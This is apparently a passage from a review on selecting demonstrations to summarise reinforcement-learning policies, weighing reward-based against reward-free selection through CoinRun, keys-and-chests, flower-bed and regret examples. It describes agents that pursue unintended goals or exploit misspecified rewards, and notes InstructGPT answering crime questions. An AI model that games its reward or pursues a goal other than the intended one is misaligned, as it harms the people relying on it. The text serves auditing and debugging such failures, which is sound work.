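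The same study shows that behaviour can also hide differences between policies. Its researchers trained several policies to imitate one set of expert data and checked that they behaved identically, although their networks represented the task differently. Groups of these policies could outperform single ones under distribution shift, which suggests that the members react differently to some new situations. Demonstrations from the original situations could not have revealed these different reactions, regardless of how they were chosen.

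### A coin at the end of the level

The best evidence about value estimates comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent still acts capably in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

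They also compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An importance score based on such estimates would not mark the moment when the agent runs past the coin as worth showing, because turning towards the coin appears to be worth no more than running on.

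The estimated values were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour as well as to the reward. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimated value was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Witty and colleagues similarly found that agents predicted returns too high in unfamiliar states.

However, the reward was correct, since an agent that missed the coin got 0 points instead of 10. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this case from one with a misspecified reward, where the unwanted behaviour scores well. CoinRun is therefore evidence against trusting learned values but not against using measured returns.

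Choosing demonstrations by their diversity also has a weakness. Suppose a tester keeps the layout of a level fixed and moves only the coin. An agent that ignores the coin and always takes its most probable action will follow the same route each time, unless it happens to touch the coin. REACT gives exact copies a fitness of zero, so it would keep one run and discard the rest. But the repetition is the fault, because the agent should change its route when the coin moves. A tester would see this immediately from the returns, which would be 10 points when the coin is at the end and 0 in most other cases.

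Two of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments support watching the agent's behaviour. In one, the agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detours take time but don't reduce the number of chests opened, so the undiscounted return can look normal even though a viewer would notice them.

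In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training didn't indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so we can't tell from the training reward whether this was a mistake. A demonstration at least shows which one the agent prefers, so the agent's owner can decide whether that is acceptable.

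### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the grid has a flower bed and the designer forgot to penalise walking on it. From one cell, the path across the bed takes four steps and returns 46, while the path around it takes six and returns 44, so the reward favours trampling the flowers. Sorting runs by return would group the runs that cross the bed with the successes, and accurate value estimates would make this worse by ranking the step onto the bed as the best move.

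*AI Safety Gridworlds* documented this kind of failure by keeping a second score that the agents never received. In several of its environments, including a boat race, agents learned to earn a high reward while scoring badly on the second measure.

Ignoring the reward removes the bias towards the flower bed, but it doesn't make a summary more likely to show the policy crossing it. If the policy crosses the bed from three of the 81 start cells, ten random starts have about a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A search for diverse positions may do no better if those three paths run close to others. Even if one of them appears, the viewer has to notice the flowers. The claim about misspecified rewards is correct, but it is at least as good a reason to look for harm directly as to look for variety.

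Outside toy environments, it can be hard to tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the speculative example of InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, which competently answered questions about how to commit crimes even though its developers had not intended it to. One conjecture is that the reward was adequate and the model generalised it wrongly. If instead the reward scored such answers highly, a search for low-scoring replies would miss them. A tester who doesn't know which explanation is right needs a method that works in both cases.

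### Two runs that differ in the last step

Demonstrations can differ in ways that don't matter to anyone. A cleaning robot that parks in ten different corners gives ten varied demonstrations, but its owner may not care about any of them. The reward at least roughly describes what the designers cared about, and a selection method that ignores it loses this information.

Imagine two runs that cover ten cells each and share the first nine. From the ninth cell, one run goes straight ahead into the target and the other goes sideways into a hole. Their returns are 50 − 9 = 41 and −50 − 9 = −59, a difference of 100. For REACT's global diversity, the shared cells are zero cells from the other path, and each run's last cell is one cell from the shared ninth cell. That gives

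- a trajectory distance of (1 + 1) / 20 = 0.1, and
- a global diversity of 0.1 / 11.3 ≈ 0.009.

A second successful run that is on average three cells away from the first has a global diversity of 0.27, thirty times that of the fall. By this measure, the fall is almost the same as the first success, and the second success is the more informative demonstration.

The other two terms raise the joint fitness only a little. Local diversity is equal because both runs visit ten cells. If the agent tried to reach the target both times and slipped on the second run, certainty is also equal, and the joint fitness stays at 0.009. If the policy instead chooses at random in the ninth cell, moving to the target with probability 0.6 and into the hole with probability 0.4, the certainties can differ. With a probability of 0.95 for each of the eight earlier actions, certainty is 0.91 on the run that reaches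 the target and 0.89 on the other, and the joint fitness is about 0.03.

A measure that recorded positions and also whether a run ended in the target, in a hole or at the time limit would separate the two runs without using any reward. Testers should record such outcomes wherever they can. But someone still has to decide that stepping into a hole deserves its own category and that stepping from gravel onto grass doesn't. Selection without the training reward therefore still depends on a judgement about what matters, which a reward also encodes.

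The two runs are also more useful together than alone, because they show the exact cell where things go wrong. A developer could look for such pairs by dividing the difference in return by the trajectory distance. The result here is 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 points per cell, compared with only 33 for a success and a fall that are three cells apart on average. Methods that maximise diversity instead discard one run of each close pair.

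### Choosing situations by regret

A low return can mean that the policy is bad or that the situation is hard. Regret separates the two:

regret = best possible return − return of this policy

Suppose the agent starts four steps from the target and falls into a hole on its second step. The best possible return is 46 and the agent gets −52, so the regret is 98. If walls enclose the agent, every policy gets −100 and the regret is zero. A search for the lowest return would show the enclosed agent first, although no policy could have done better.

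Regret is the best argument against ignoring the reward, because it can reveal a wrongly learned goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses regret to choose training situations. In one of its tasks, a mouse gets 1 point for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, so training for the highest average return may settle on this behavior. But the mouse's regret in that one maze can be close to 1, so a search for high regret will find it.

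Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of the mazes considered. The proof assumes the policy can observe the whole maze, and a slightly different bound holds when it can't.

Their experiments compared training on randomly drawn mazes with training that favours mazes of high regret. In the corner task, random training produced mice that ignored the cheese unless about 10 per cent of mazes had it away from the corner. All the regret-based methods worked when the share was 1 per cent. The most flexible one also edited mazes to make new ones. When given exact regret figures by a program that solved each maze, it did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

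They used regret to train policies, but a tester could run the same kind of search on a finished policy and show people the situations it finds. One of their figures comes close to this. They took one maze layout, put the cheese in each of 122 positions, and coloured each position by the mouse's average return, which shows where the cheese has to be for the mouse to find it. If a mouse always heads for the corner, the 122 trajectories would be nearly identical, and ranking them by diversity would hide the pattern.

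Regret is hard to use for choosing demonstrations because the best possible return is usually unknown. In a version of the keys and chests task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the same maze. This was difficult in the unusual mazes, where the agent rarely did well by chance. With these estimates, the flexible method did worse than random training. A tester who relies on such estimates could miss a failure in a situation where the agent has never succeeded.

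The other weakness of regret is that every error in the reward carries over to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual situations, and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong there. In the flower bed example, the path across the flowers has a regret of zero and the path around them has a regret of 2, so a search for high regret would pick out the careful run as the mistake.

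### Reward as a test of reward-free selection

Altmann and colleagues leave the training reward out of REACT's fitness function, then use it to check whether the final set of demonstrations is diverse, by looking at the spread of returns or at fidelity. This makes the check more informative. If the search had maximised the spread of returns, a wide spread would show only that the search worked. Because it maximised something else, the check could have given an unfavourable result, and for two of the three arm policies in the extended study it did.

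However, the check is less independent than it seems, because spreading out the start cells in the grids also spreads out the returns. In the extended study, Altmann and colleagues tested the parts of the joint fitness separately. Searching for global diversity alone gave slightly higher fidelity than the full formula in the flat grid and also did better on the arm policy with the least training. Searching for local diversity alone gave a fidelity near zero in both grids, as did searching for certainty alone in the grid with holes, where the full formula did best. The reward-based check thus mainly favours runs that are far apart and barely detects the kinds of variety that the other two terms measure.

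The reward also influenced how Altmann and colleagues assessed the design. They compared mutation and recombination rates by the spread of returns and path lengths in the final runs. Returns were therefore part of the evidence about which settings worked, although the researchers did not use them to select individual runs for a summary.

Altmann and colleagues also interpret the check differently depending on the result. For the arm policy trained for 150,000 steps, REACT's fidelity was lower than that of random starts. They argue that fidelity doesn't fully capture the benefit of seeing the arm move through a wider region, even when the outcomes are similar. That may well be true, but then high fidelity elsewhere is also incomplete evidence of a good summary. They conclude that they assessed the demonstrations with fidelity "rather than using the environmental return", although they compute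 fidelity from returns.

The spread of returns is a fair check on whether the selected runs have different outcomes, but it can't show that the runs help a viewer, and it is unsuitable when the policy's reward is in doubt. Asking viewers to predict the agent's next move would test a summary without using the reward. In the grids, regret would be a better measure than return because it removes the spread caused by distance.

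### Combining reward and variety

The least intrusive compromise is to choose runs without using the reward and display the return beside each one. In the flower bed example, the viewer would see a return of 46 for the run that tramples the flowers and 44 for the detour, and could conclude that the reward is wrong. But the display can't help if the summary leaves out the important run, and a viewer who trusts the number may take 46 as a sign of good behaviour. Hiding the number doesn't stop people looking for it, since some participants who saw Amir and Amir's Pac-Man clips with the score removed judged the agents by how much of the board they had cleared.

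A single return also combines several aims. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* splits the agent's action values into parts and displays them as bars next to still images of HIGHLIGHTS states. Suppose a car values overtaking at 8 for speed and −3 for safety, and staying in lane at 2 for speed and 0 for safety. The totals are 5 and 2, and the bars show that overtaking scores higher because of speed. The researchers tested whether people could identify agents' preferences from these displays. This test suits the method because the bars show what the agent expects to gain. Like all value estimates, though, they may differ from what the agent actually gets.

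Another option is to treat the return as one more dimension of diversity. Returns in the grid with holes can range from −150 (a fall on the last of the 100 steps) to 49, so a difference of 100 is about half the range. If the joint fitness included this fraction alongside local diversity and certainty, the fitness of the fall in the last step would rise from about 0.03 to 0.51, and REACT would probably keep it. A difference of 15 points between two successes at different distances would count for only 0.08. The search would still keep unusual runs with ordinary returns, because return is only one of several ways to differ. But the designer has to choose the scale, and a single run with an extreme return can make all other differences look small.

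HIGHLIGHTS-DIV considers both importance and difference. This avoids summaries full of trivial moments or near-copies, but a state can be left out because its value estimates are wrong, as they were in CoinRun. Amir and Amir suggest basing importance on regret, which would help where someone can compute the best return independently of the agent. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for failures instead of important states. It uses quality-diversity search and reports finding diverse faults without a larger test budget. A list of different faults is much more useful than ten examples of the same crash, provided the tester can define a fault.

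A separate measure of harm can detect damage that a misspecified reward leaves out. In the grid, it might count steps on the flower bed. The designers may not have been able to include such a measure in the reward, because testers often know more than the designers did and can use slower methods. A person can inspect 200 finished runs for damage but can't score every step of a training process that lasts for millions of steps. Someone still has to think of the harm first, so a measure of trampled flowers won't register a broken window.

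### Debugging, choosing and auditing

A developer debugging a policy usually has the reward, the simulator and a fairly clear idea of what counts as failure, so reward should play a large part in choosing demonstrations. The developer can search for runs with high regret, use diversity to avoid repeats, and then look for a successful run as close as possible to each failure. Some runs chosen without the reward are still worthwhile, because behaviour such as a detour to collect useless keys may hardly affect the return.

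A buyer choosing between agents should run them from the same starts and watch the runs in which they behave differently. The returns also help if both agents were trained on the same reward and it measures what the buyer wants. If one company rewarded its delivery robot for speed and another company rewarded its robot for careful handling, the returns are not comparable, and the buyer needs a common measure, such as the number of damaged parcels. If the robots score equally on that measure, the buyer can only choose between them by their behaviour, such as how close they pass to people.

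The case for selecting demonstrations without the reward is strongest in an audit of a policy whose reward is unavailable or in doubt. An auditor may have a robot but not the reward its manufacturer used, and so can't use returns, regret or possibly value estimates. The auditor can still use positions, actions and outcomes, but can measure the policy's certainty only if its action probabilities are visible. The auditor should vary the surroundings as well as the agent's start, and keep some runs in which the surroundings changed but the behaviour didn't. Otherwise an agent that ignores the coin will appear in the summary as a single successful run.

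An auditor who has the training reward but distrusts it still loses evidence by ignoring it. Comparing the reward with a separate measure of harm helps show what kind of fault a run contains.

| | No harm recorded | Harm recorded |
|---|---|---|
| High return | The policy probably works as intended, unless the harm measure misses something | The reward probably fails to penalise the harm |
| Low return | The policy may be incompetent or pursuing the wrong goal | The policy fails by both standards |

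A run across the flower bed belongs in the top right cell, and a run in which a CoinRun agent goes past the coin belongs in the bottom left. An auditor with time to watch ten demonstrations could take two from each cell and use the last two for runs unlike any of the others, in case they show a harm that nobody thought to measure.
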